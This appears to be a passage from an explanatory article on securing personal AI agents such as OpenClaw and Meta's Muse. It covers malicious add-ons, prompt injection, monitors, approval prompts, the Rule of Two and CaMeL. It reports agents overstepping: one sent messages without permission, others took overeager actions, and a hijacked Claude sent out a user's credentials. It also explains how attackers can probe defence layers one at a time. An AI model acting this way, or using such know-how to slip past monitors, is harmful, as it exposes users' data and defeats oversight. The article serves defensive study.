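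The security firm Koi Security disclosed the campaign on 1 February. It had examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which used fake prerequisites to install a password stealer for Macs (The Hacker News, 2026). ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) compares the method to ClickFix, because convincing documentation led victims to install the malware themselves. The stealers took keys for language models and servers, passwords saved in browsers, and data from cryptocurrency wallets.

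Later counts were higher. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that Koi raised its figure to 824 as the marketplace grew, while *ASTELD* attributes a count of at least 824, among more than 10,700 skills, to another firm, Bitdefender. By 5 February, researchers had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. One person can upload hundreds of near-copies, so these totals mainly show how active a few attackers were, not how many victims they had. Koi's 12% is also not the chance that a user installed a malicious skill, because that depends on which skills people download, and the attackers had faked the download counts.

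Marketplaces now scan for malicious skills but still miss some. *MalSkills* (2026) applied a new detection tool to about 150,000 skills from seven marketplaces. The tool flagged 620, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three marketplaces, including ClawHub, that already had security checks. Another five malicious skills later got past ClawHub's scanners, according to TechRadar's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*. Unit 42, the security team that found them, writes in *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* that some committed what it calls "agentic financial fraud". ClawHub removed all five and banned the accounts behind them.

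Scanning is hard, as the 220 false alarms in the *MalSkills* test show, because legitimate skills also download programs and use credentials to contact outside servers, which is often what people install them for. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service that ClawHub uses, distinguishes carelessly written skills from deliberately malicious ones, but careless code can look dangerous too. A skill can also do harm through written instructions, without any malicious code for a scanner to find. An instruction to send a copy of every invoice to a certain address could be a useful bookkeeping feature or a theft, depending on whose address it is.

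### Add-ons that change after approval

A ClawHavoc skill was malicious from the day its maker published it, so a perfect check at installation would have caught it. That check wouldn't help with an add-on that starts out harmless and changes later. Its maker might sell it, lose control of the account or add features. The Chrome extension The Great Suspender was popular and useful for years, but its developer sold it in 2020, and Google removed it as malware in 2021.

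Connectors change often, usually for innocent reasons, but even innocent changes can increase what a hijacked agent can do. Dropbox's connector, for example, gained tools that can destroy data.

Some skills can change their behaviour without a new version. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, describes one that makes the agent fetch and run code from the attacker's server at the start of every later session, even if the user never uses the skill again. The attacker can replace that code at any time without changing the file in the marketplace. A legitimate skill that loads code from its maker's server would carry a similar risk if someone took over the server.

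The available scans provide little evidence of how often harmless skills later become malicious. *Technical Report* (2026) manually confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, but its scan checked only one version of each skill, so it could miss a skill that was malicious in another version.

An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the version the user approved and asking again before an update adds new powers. But this delays security fixes, and users may get tired of the questions. A reasonable compromise would be to install small fixes automatically and ask only when an add-on gains a new tool, a wider scope or a new place to send data. Code that an add-on loads from outside would have to count as part of the add-on, or its maker could use it to bypass the approval step.

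### Control panels and the operator's store

People who run OpenClaw themselves have to protect its control panel. The gateway, which controls who may talk to the agent, should normally accept connections only from the owner. If it is open to the internet without a password, anyone who finds it can give the agent orders as the owner can. One Reddit post collected by Akhond and colleagues mentions more than 900 exposed gateways leaking keys and chats. The number is uncertain, because they treat such posts as reports, not confirmed vulnerabilities. But the mistake is easy to make when the owner is also the system administrator.

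Meta runs the gateway for Muse users, so they don't have to set one up, but they have to trust Meta with their credentials. Each user's agent has its own computer in Meta's cloud, which also stores that user's credentials. According to Columbus, the credentials are in a separate store outside the part of the computer where the agent runs, and a program called Sentinel inserts the real token only as a request leaves. An attacker who broke into one user's computer, or a hijacked agent that escaped from its confined part, might therefore reach only that user's credentials.

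This separation is much better than one big database of everyone's tokens, but Meta builds and manages all the machines, so a flaw in their shared software or a stolen administrator account might expose many of them. Meta plans to add a "Confidential VM" later in 2026 to restrict its own access to user data, which would also reduce what an attacker who broke into Meta could take.

If an operator's credential store were breached, its users would have to cancel every credential in it. Maria's mail settings list the agent's OAuth access, but if she has given the agent an API key, she has to remember which service issued the key and cancel it there. Employers have the same problem. Columbus points out that controls that monitor only OAuth grants won't detect when an employee gives Muse a key to a company system.

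### What OpenClaw users report

Akhond and colleagues studied which of these problems people report. They collected more than 25,000 posts about OpenClaw from 13 Reddit forums, covering January to July 2026, and used two language models to find those about security. Both models flagged the same 1,218 posts, and human reviewers kept 162 of them. The researchers also collected 358 issues labelled as security-related from OpenClaw's GitHub page, where users and developers report faults, and kept the 180 that described a concrete concern.

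They counted 521 instances and sorted them using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The largest group, at 35.3%, was access control failures, such as open gateways, weak logins and agents acting beyond their permissions. One user who had connected OpenClaw to two chat services said it started sending messages without permission. Exposure of private data accounted for 18.4%, injection for 16.7%, running untrusted code, including malicious skills, for 11.7%, and poorly protected credentials for 6.7%. The rest involved network settings, runaway use of resources and poor monitoring.

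Injection gets much of the attention in research on agents, but it accounts for only a sixth of these reports, and that sixth includes ordinary input-checking errors. Its share of the danger may be larger, because the categories measure how often people mention a weakness, not how much harm it does. The researchers also note that data exposure often results from an access or injection failure.

The count also gives Reddit more weight than GitHub. Reddit supplied 63% of the weaknesses from fewer reports, because a Reddit post yielded about two on average and a GitHub issue only slightly more than one. Many people on Reddit write about what they fear or have read, so their posts are better evidence of what worries users than of what has gone wrong.

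Even as a count of Reddit posts, 162 may be well below the true number. The researchers checked four samples, totaling 500 posts, from the some 24,000 that the filter had rejected, and found none relevant. That's reassuring, but about 0.6% of the rejected posts could still be relevant, which would be around 140 posts, almost as many as the researchers kept. They describe their counts as lower bounds.

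Even a better filter would miss cases that never reach a public forum. Researchers often report serious flaws to developers in private, companies rarely discuss their incidents on Reddit, and someone whose token was stolen may not notice. The study also covers only OpenClaw. Muse users can't leave a gateway open, so the share of access failures might be quite different for them.

The researchers also extracted 543 suggested mitigations from the comments under the 162 Reddit posts and grouped them into seven strategies. Limiting what the agent can access was the most common, at 27%, followed by isolating it from the rest of the computer (17%), monitoring what it does (14%) and being careful about add-ons (12%). Better handling of credentials, human approval and restricting network access each made up about 10%. One commenter advised users to write their own skills and not to trust any in the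 store.

These percentages show what people recommend, but the study didn't test whether the recommendations work. Most of the advice is sensible and familiar from other software, but following it is a lot of work for someone who installed an assistant to save time. Akhond and colleagues argue that developers should build these protections in by default. That seems right for access limits and isolation, although a user who runs the software can still switch them off.

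The Frontier Model Forum addresses its security guidance to developers, deployers and users, and each of them can repair only some of the entry points:

| Entry point | What the attacker gains | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads or remembers | Use of the agent's authority | Model developer and operator, but only partly; the user can reduce permissions |
| Credentials on a device | Direct access to accounts, without the agent's approval steps | Operator, by protecting storage; user or service, by cancelling the credentials |
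| The agent's app | Control of the agent, possibly on several devices | Operator |
| Malicious add-on | Whatever the agent, or the computer it runs on, can reach | Marketplace, by removing it; user, by uninstalling it and replacing exposed credentials |
| Add-on or connector that changes | Powers that the user never approved | Its maker; operator, by asking the user again |
| Misleading tool description | More tasks and data sent to the attacker's tool | Marketplace and operator |
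| Open control panel | The owner's control over the agent, and perhaps stored keys and chats | User; developer, through safer default settings |
| Operator's store | Possibly many users' credentials at once | Operator; services, by cancelling tokens |

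## The case for releasing agents with layered defences

Nobody can close every entry point, and the companies that sell personal agents don't promise to. They argue that agents are very useful and that, although no single defence is perfect, several partly independent ones make successful attacks rare and difficult. They also argue that wide use reveals faults that they can quickly repair. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ in emphasis, but all four release agents on roughly this reasoning.

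### What waiting would cost

Meta (2026) expects Muse to get a higher price for its owner's car, lower a bill, and adjust a training plan as the rest of the owner's life changes. In an essay quoted by SecurityWeek, Mark Zuckerberg went further, writing that everyone will have an agent working around the clock on their relationships, health, career and finances. Critics called the essay fantastical.

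Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine and makes developers more productive. It argues that as agents take over work that once needed a person or a team, the benefits lost by not using them grow until they outweigh the risk, provided the maker can limit the damage. Anthropic applied that condition in April 2026, when it judged the possible damage from its model Claude Mythos Preview too great for release.

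Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for corporate security chiefs, adds that employees forbidden to use an agent tend to use one anyway, which leaves the company with no monitoring and usually no off switch. Consumers may act similarly. If no company sold a well-defended agent, Maria could install OpenClaw and manage its security herself. But most of the 10 million people who set up Muse in its first six weeks probably wouldn't have done that, so the release exposed far more people to attack than it kept from using a less secure agent.

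The benefit is also poorly measured. Meta's figures for users and purchases show that people want agents but don't measure how much time or money agents save them.

### Phishing and card fraud

One argument for releasing agents is that hijacking is another kind of fraud, to be kept at a tolerable level. In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection with online scams and wrote that neither is likely ever to be completely solved. Phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into handing over a password or money, is about thirty years old. Mail providers filter out most of it, and people keep using email even though some still fall for the rest. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, estimates that card fraud costs roughly six or seven cents per $100 spent worldwide. Banks block suspicious payments, refund most victims and treat the remaining losses as a cost of doing business.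 Anthropic similarly advises security chiefs to make the risk of hijacked agents "legible and bounded" rather than aim for zero.

The comparison works well for shopping. Maria would probably notice a strange purchase on her statement, her bank could reverse the charge, and a single-use card number limits what a thief can take. Eligible Muse purchases through Stripe's Link also include free returns and cover for lost or damaged items, but these protect her more against a bad shop than against a hijacked agent.

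It works less well for leaked mail, which no refund can reverse and which Maria may never notice. Anthropic points out that when planted text leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Card companies learn about fraud partly from victims who complain about charges they don't recognise. If the victims of a mail leak notice nothing, the operator has far fewer complaints to learn from.

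### The layers

Suppose the dishonest seller emails Maria's agent again, hoping to get her tax letters. His first obstacle is the model's training. Developers train a model on emails and web pages that contain instructions, and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. Tarek Sheasha, a Meta vice president, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that Meta trained the model behind Muse to be aware of prompt injection. But training only changes what a model tends to do. Meta admits in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that its model is still susceptible to attackers who adapt their prompt injections.

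A classifier, often a smaller and faster model, can also flag text in the email that looks like planted instructions before the main model reads it. Anthropic wants tool results checked the same way as web pages, and accepts the added delay. But legitimate email is also full of instructions. Blocking every "please send me the form by Friday" would make the agent useless, so the classifier has to let some doubtful text through.

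If the seller's text gets that far, a monitor can still check what the agent is about to do. A request to open tax letters during a search for shoes should stand out. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a monitor called auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. Google has described a monitor for its Chrome browser that receives details of the proposed action but not the web page, so the page's author can't address it directly.

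Isolation can work even when an attacker has completely fooled the model, because software or hardware outside the model decides what the agent can reach. A password that never enters the agent's part of the machine can't leak from it. Anthropic recommends building these limits first and steering the model's behaviour second. The limits can also mean fewer interruptions for the user. Permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic let Claude Code write only inside its project folder and cut off its network access by default.

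Approval prompts let the user block the remaining risky actions, but they only help if she reads them. Claude Code users approved about 93% of their prompts. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives know that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex. Muse therefore asks for approval of sensitive actions but carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

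Muse shows users a log of everything it has done and plans to do, so they can later undo some mistakes and perhaps work out how an attacker got in. Companies also pay outsiders who report flaws, up to $300,000 in Meta's case, which gives people who find flaws a legal way to sell them.

### How Muse combines them

Meta's staff began using Muse themselves in early 2026. They gave it access to their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, which Sheasha says "didn't always work out as planned". They designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack.

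Each user's cloud computer is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which Meta divides into two parts. One part, which Sheasha calls the runtime cell, contains the harness, the user's working files and the agent's tools. The cell handles strangers' text, so Meta restricts what programs inside it can do. Even a program with full administrator rights in the cell has only the rights of an unprivileged account outside it. The other part contains the credential store, the classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs, and Sentinel, a separate process that checks everything on its way out.

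When the agent tries to search Maria's mailbox, Sentinel checks for a policy that covers the request and prompts Maria for approval if it finds none, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). It can also block the request. Maria can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Sentinel adds the real token only to requests it allows. The approval prompt goes to Maria without passing through the model, so a hijacked model can't approve its own request.

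Vellum, which sells a competing agent, describes a further rule. Sentinel marks any process in the agent's part of the machine that has read untrusted content and stops it from taking outside actions without approval. This would block the seller's path back to himself. But nearly all of Maria's errands involve strangers' text, so a strict version of the rule would require her approval for almost everything. A looser version would need exceptions that an attacker could look for.

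The seller can therefore get the tax letters only if their text passes the classifiers and fools the model, and Sentinel allows or Maria approves the request that follows. This is much harder than fooling a model alone. But Sentinel can still be a confused deputy if the seller's request falls within Maria's existing permissions.

The design protects users from their agents more than from Meta. Meta's policies forbid it to look inside users' machines, but SiliconANGLE reports that Meta's David Singleton told Wired the company technically could. In the planned "Confidential VM", users would hold the keys.

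### Independent and linked layers

Anthropic's published figures allow a rough estimate of how often an attack would get past several layers of defence. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them, they succeeded 5–6% of the time. Suppose a monitor then misses 17% of the harmful actions and the user approves 93% of those it misses. If the three layers are independent, the chance that a single attempt gets past all of them is 0.1% × 17% × 93%, or about 1 in 6,300. The table uses 5.5% as the benchmark success rate for 100 attempts.

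| Defences | One attempt | 100 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 5.5% (1 in 18) |
| Model, monitor and approval, all independent | 0.016% (1 in 6,300) | 0.87% (1 in 115) |
| The same, but a quarter of the attacks that fool the model automatically fool the monitor | 0.035% (1 in 2,800) | 1.9% (1 in 52) |
| The same, but every attack that fools the model fools the monitor | 0.093% (1 in 1,100) | 5.1% (1 in 20) |

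These numbers come from different tests, so they illustrate the argument but don't estimate anyone's actual risk. The 17% is for agents that overstep without any attacker involved. The 93% covers all permission prompts, most of them presumably harmless, and users might refuse a suspicious one more often. If they don't, requiring their approval adds almost no protection.

Layered defences work much better when the layers fail independently. If one weakness always defeats both the model and the monitor, an attack is about six times as likely to succeed as it would be with independent layers. Even the weaker dependence in the third row more than doubles the risk. Some dependence seems likely because many monitors and classifiers are themselves language models, trained on similar text and the same known attacks.

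In an internal Anthropic test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee by email into starting Claude Code with instructions that included sending out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Its defences against injection look for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. An approval prompt might not have helped much either, because the researcher had already fooled the person who would answer it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files Claude could read and where it could send data would have stopped the attack.

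Isolated defences can also fail together. According to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026), the security firm NebuSec took full control of a Muse user's virtual machine, which gave it access to the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel. NebuSec says the flaws are no longer present.

Multiplying the percentages also assumes that the attacker has to beat every layer at once. Suppose each of three layers stops nine attempts in ten. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which layer stopped an attempt, and can work on each layer separately, needs about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in all. The researchers who found EchoLeak got past three of Microsoft's defences. People who can open a Muse account can practise on their own agent, so operators have good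 reason to reveal as little as possible about why an attempt failed.

### Finding faults through use

There is decent evidence that companies repair faults after release. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed them by making the program wait for consent before it processes the project's settings. Less than three weeks after Muse's launch, Reuters reported that an outside researcher had disclosed, through Meta's bounty programme, a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine (*Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Meta can also update its cloud service for all users at once, while OpenClaw's users have to update their own copies.

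Repairs are sometimes slow. The flaw in Claude's Chrome extension stayed open for weeks after Manifold reported it. Most of these discoveries required skilled people with access to the product, not millions of customers, and Meta already had some of those people in a private bounty programme before the launch. It could have kept Muse in that programme for longer. A wide release brings unusual combinations of accounts and real criminals, which a small test can't fully imitate, but users suffer much of the harm from whatever those criminals find first.

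The strongest reason to expect scale to make agents safer is that an operator with many users can spot a mass attack early. At a rate of 1 in 6,300, one email sent to each of 10 million owners would hijack about 1,600 agents. If the operator recognised the email after the first 100,000 copies and blocked the rest, the attack would hijack about 16. Someone with a grudge against Maria would send only one email, so the operator would have no pattern to recognise.

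## The case for limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Many security researchers want Maria to be safe even when an attack goes unrecognised. They assume any model that has read a stranger's text may already be following the stranger's instructions, so they want rules outside the model that hold even then. They accept that an agent under such rules will do less for its owner.

One argument for limiting what a hijacked agent can do is that a filter's catch rate overstates its protection against a persistent attacker. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, which Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls "very much a failing grade" for web security. A filter that stopped 95% of accidents would prevent most of the harm, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through. Claude Opus 4.7's benchmark results show this on a small scale,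 as they got much worse once attackers could adapt.

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a computer user who may fall for phishing. A good operating system protects its core files even when that happens. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while both the agent and its defences depend on today's language models. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action.

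These researchers disagree with the companies less than it seems. Anthropic also recommends building enforced limits first, and Meta published one of the best-known rules of this kind. The two sides differ over how to handle tasks that don't fit within the limits. The companies rely on training, classifiers and monitors for those tasks, while the researchers would drop the task or leave the decision to a person.

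### Two properties out of three

In the simplest version of this idea, an agent should never combine the three parts of Willison's trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Grok, in which researchers had shown that this combination let attackers steal data. The vendors quickly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route for sending data out.

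No vendor can impose these limits for someone who combines tools from several makers. A mail connector gives the agent both private data and strangers' text, and a browser tool from another company lets it send that data out. Each tool may be harmless alone. Willison advises people who mix tools this way, including most people running OpenClaw, to avoid the combination entirely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent may have at most two of three properties within one session:

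- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that deletes Maria's calendar without sending anything to anyone. If an errand needs all three properties, the agent may not run on its own, and a person or "another reliable means of validation" has to check it.

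A mail assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies has all three. Meta describes three ways to bring such an assistant within the rule, and for Maria they would look like this:

| Limit | What still works unattended | What goes, or waits for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Reads mail only from people she trusts (B and C) | Searching that mail, replying to it, changing her calendar | Anything involving shops, new contacts or strangers |
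| Has no access to private data or accounts (A and C) | Research on public websites | Nearly everything a mail assistant is for |
| Sends only to trusted recipients, or after she has checked the draft (A and B) | Summarising and searching all her mail, drafting replies | Replies to strangers, purchases, deletions, and web addresses that the agent composes itself |

Most people would choose the last row, but it has weak points. Maria may approve a draft without reading it, as Meta acknowledges. Messages to trusted recipients can also do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a hijacked assistant could ask the user's coworker to approve something sensitive, and no data would need to leave the company.

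The rule applies to one session at a time, but a poisoned note in the agent's memory carries over into later sessions. Notes drawn from untrusted text would therefore have to count as untrusted whenever the agent uses them.

Muse has all three properties and does some tasks without asking for approval, so whether it follows Meta's rule depends on whether Sentinel's checks count as reliable validation. Meta admitted in 2025 that the rule would be hard to apply to background work, where asking a person is "disruptive or ineffective", and said it would look into using oversight agents for some approvals. An attacker can fool a second model too, so Willison wants protection that doesn't depend on one.

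### CaMeL, one request at a time

The Rule of Two treats a whole session as safe or unsafe. A finer-grained method tracks each piece of data through the task. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting the agent into one model that plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

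In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built on this with CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a system they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In an example similar to one in Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Maria asks her agent to find Bob's address in her latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

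1. The planning model receives her request and a description of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as coming from outside.
3. The second model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address. The address inherits the email's label.
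4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. Fetching mail is always allowed. Sending is allowed only if the recipient is trusted, so the reminder goes out if Maria's policies already list the address, and otherwise the agent asks her.

Suppose the latest email came from the dishonest seller. An instruction in it to forward the tax letters would reach only the model without tools, and the program has no step that opens the letters. The seller might still get that model to return his own address instead of Bob's. Willison's 2023 design would then have sent him the reminder, a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out and Willison accepted. CaMeL's interpreter would detect that the address is unknown and came from an email, and would prompt the user before sending the reminder.

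For every value in the program, CaMeL thus keeps the kind of record that was missing when Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file.

Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and it dates from the 1970s. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains the two kinds of label it uses. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from a mixture is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Maria, her brother and her accountant may read one document, and Maria, her brother and her doctor may read another, only Maria and her brother may read a summary of both.

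In their view, two policies cover most tools. A consequential action may go ahead if untrusted text played no part in the decision to take it. Sending data may also go ahead if every recipient is allowed to read it.

### What the labels miss

Labels that record where a value came from don't show whether it is true. If Maria asks her assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, a stranger's calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a step, but it can change the contents of the message. The entry doesn't need to contain an instruction, because an invitation with the wrong time is enough to make the schedule wrong.

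Defenders of this approach can fairly reply that false information misleads people too, and that the fixed plan limits the damage to one errand. That is more reassuring for a schedule than for an invoice, where the false information may be the amount to pay. A policy could require Maria's approval for any amount that came from an outside source, but she would then have to approve nearly every invoice.

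Some ordinary requests are hard to secure with any fixed plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user asking a mail assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The agent will predictably read the email, search the mailbox and write back, but the sender decides what it searches for and receives the answer. If the sender asks for last year's tax letters, the agent can hand them over without departing from the plan. A confidentiality label would stop this, but it would also block most legitimate replies that draw on private mail, so someone has to review the reply before it is sent.

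CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that each ran CaMeL, in which a coordinating agent passed a summary of database records to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request, including an instruction that someone had planted in the database, so it sent private data to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps tool results out of the instructions.

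CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) showed in *The LLMbda Calculus* that some programs could reveal a private fact without the labels recording it, and that repeated retries could make the leak worse. They wrote a small programming language for agents and proved, with a computer checking every step, that its labels don't miss this kind of leak. Attacks on an agent built in the language succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on simulated banking tasks.

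All these systems rely on the user and the tools being honest, so they don't defend against malicious skills or misleading tool descriptions.

### What it costs in finished tasks

Researchers usually measure how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness with AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving mail, banking, chat and travel. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on it. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), against 59 (61%) for SecureClaw. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five undefended models on the same tasks, and four of them completed between 73% and 89%. The two tests differed in more than the use of CaMeL, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to CaMeL alone.

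A better comparison runs the same models with and without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues did this on 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark and found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points, which suggests that better planners cope better with planning before they see the data. But these tests were run with CaMeL's policies turned off, and Garby and colleagues report that turning them on halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes.

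Some of CaMeL's good security scores may come from the agent taking few actions. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested CaMeL with one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and counted 5,581 attack cases in which it stayed secure but didn't finish the user's task. In 4,706 of those cases, the agent made at most two tool calls. The model often failed to write the complete program that CaMeL needs. Developers of competing systems ran both this test and SecureClaw's, and they had less reason to tune CaMeL than their own systems.

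The benefit also varies by model. In a version of AgentDojo for several cooperating agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of the improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 1.5% of the time, and attacks on GPT-5.5 never did. Someone who favours layered defences could object that CaMeL would make the strongest models 13 points less useful in exchange for protection they hardly need. Peters-Gill and colleagues answer that the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and that attackers who adapt have had some success against every frontier model in a large test. That seems right to me as far as it goes, since the case for outside limits rests on attackers who adapt, but it also means AgentDojo can't show how much the limits are worth.

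Defences of this kind reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but Kolluri and colleagues object that this figure comes from a comparison with an undefended agent that nobody checks. Real agents often stop for approval before they do anything consequential. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before each such action finished 24.3% of tasks without needing a person, while their own labelled agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. By this measure, the labels make an agent more independent, because it has to ask only when a policy check fails. The advantage would be smaller over an agent like Muse, which doesn't ask about every action.

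### When the plan depends on the reading

A planner that never sees the email can't adjust its plan to anything unexpected in it. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo hides this problem because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. A request to pay a particular bill, for instance, always means reading the file and sending the money.

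One test used 60 longer tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task requires replanning and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. With the CaMeL defense, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any of the tasks. GPT-4o with no defense completed 53%.

The zero follows almost directly from the test's design, which includes no task that CaMeL could plan in advance. It doesn't show how many of Maria's errands would also be impossible to plan. Her shoe order is mostly predictable, but a sold-out size or an unexpected question at the checkout could break the plan. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask for confirmation, so when a policy blocked a step, the agents couldn't use the usual solution of asking the user to approve it.

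Other defences did better on the same tasks. DRIFT, which also plans first but can approve later changes, completed 30–37% of the tasks with the three commercial models, and 1–3% of attacks succeeded. A model that Meta trained to resist injection completed 55% of the tasks with no outside limits, but 9% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues concede that their attacks are weak against the newest models, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

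Several newer systems let the planner read untrusted text but then limit what it can do. In Microsoft's FIDES, the planner needs approval for consequential actions after it opens an email. Prudentia also lets the agent ask the user to vouch for the email. If Maria's colleague emails her a list of ten jobs, the agent can ask her once and then do all ten without asking again. With the model o4-mini, this cut requests for human help from 36.8 to 19.2 over the whole benchmark, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

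However, vouching for an email is riskier than approving one action, because Maria is accepting everything in it, including text she may not be able to see. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would judge correctly and left the design of the approval screen to later work. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies labels to an agent's command line, also assumes an ideal approver. Under that assumption, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a looser sandbox. Fewer approval requests might lead people to read each one more carefully, but neither test involved real users.

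*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how different arrangements of agents affect the usefulness lost to enforcing information-flow control, and concluded that rearranging them can recover only part of it. Recovering more would take good ways of deciding when restricted data may be released.

### Policies for clicks

Those decisions have to be written as policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues admit that CaMeL depends on users to specify and maintain them. This makes Willison "deeply nervous", because he finds such rules hard to get right even after two decades in application security. Operators could instead write sensible defaults, so that Maria would only have to add exceptions. That could work well for mail and payments, which involve a small number of actions with clear meanings.

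CaMeL works badly for agents that use a browser. A policy can refer to sending an email, but a click might log in, delete a file or place an order, depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents. Since the planner can't see the screen, it has to write a branch for everything that might appear there. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

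The branches also gave attackers a new way to misdirect the agent, because a web page that can't add a step to the plan can still make the agent take the wrong branch. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, for example, could lead the agent to an attacker's site by a route the plan already allows. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and asking a second model to confirm what the first had found, but they showed that an attacker could get around both defenses. For an agent like Muse, which fills in forms on sites built for humans, this is a more serious weakness than any in the mail examples.

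### Narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it is more productive to build agents for particular jobs than to keep trying to secure an agent that can do anything. They describe six designs, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Design | How it works | What a stranger's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through those results |
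| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Change the contents of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model examines each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only by reference | Distort what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program in advance | Distort values inside the program |
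| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer through the retrieved data |

The third design suits tasks like finding this month's invoices and sending them to an accountant. One copy of the model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is sent to the accountant, which the attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake invoice.

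The researchers expect a fixed plan to make a mail and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. AgentDyn's results suggest the opposite, but its tasks span several applications and deliberately include surprises. A person could reasonably use a tightly limited agent for routine mail and handle the more awkward tasks themselves. That would be safer than using Muse, but the agent would be much less like the assistant Meta is advertising.

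### Treating the agent like an operating system

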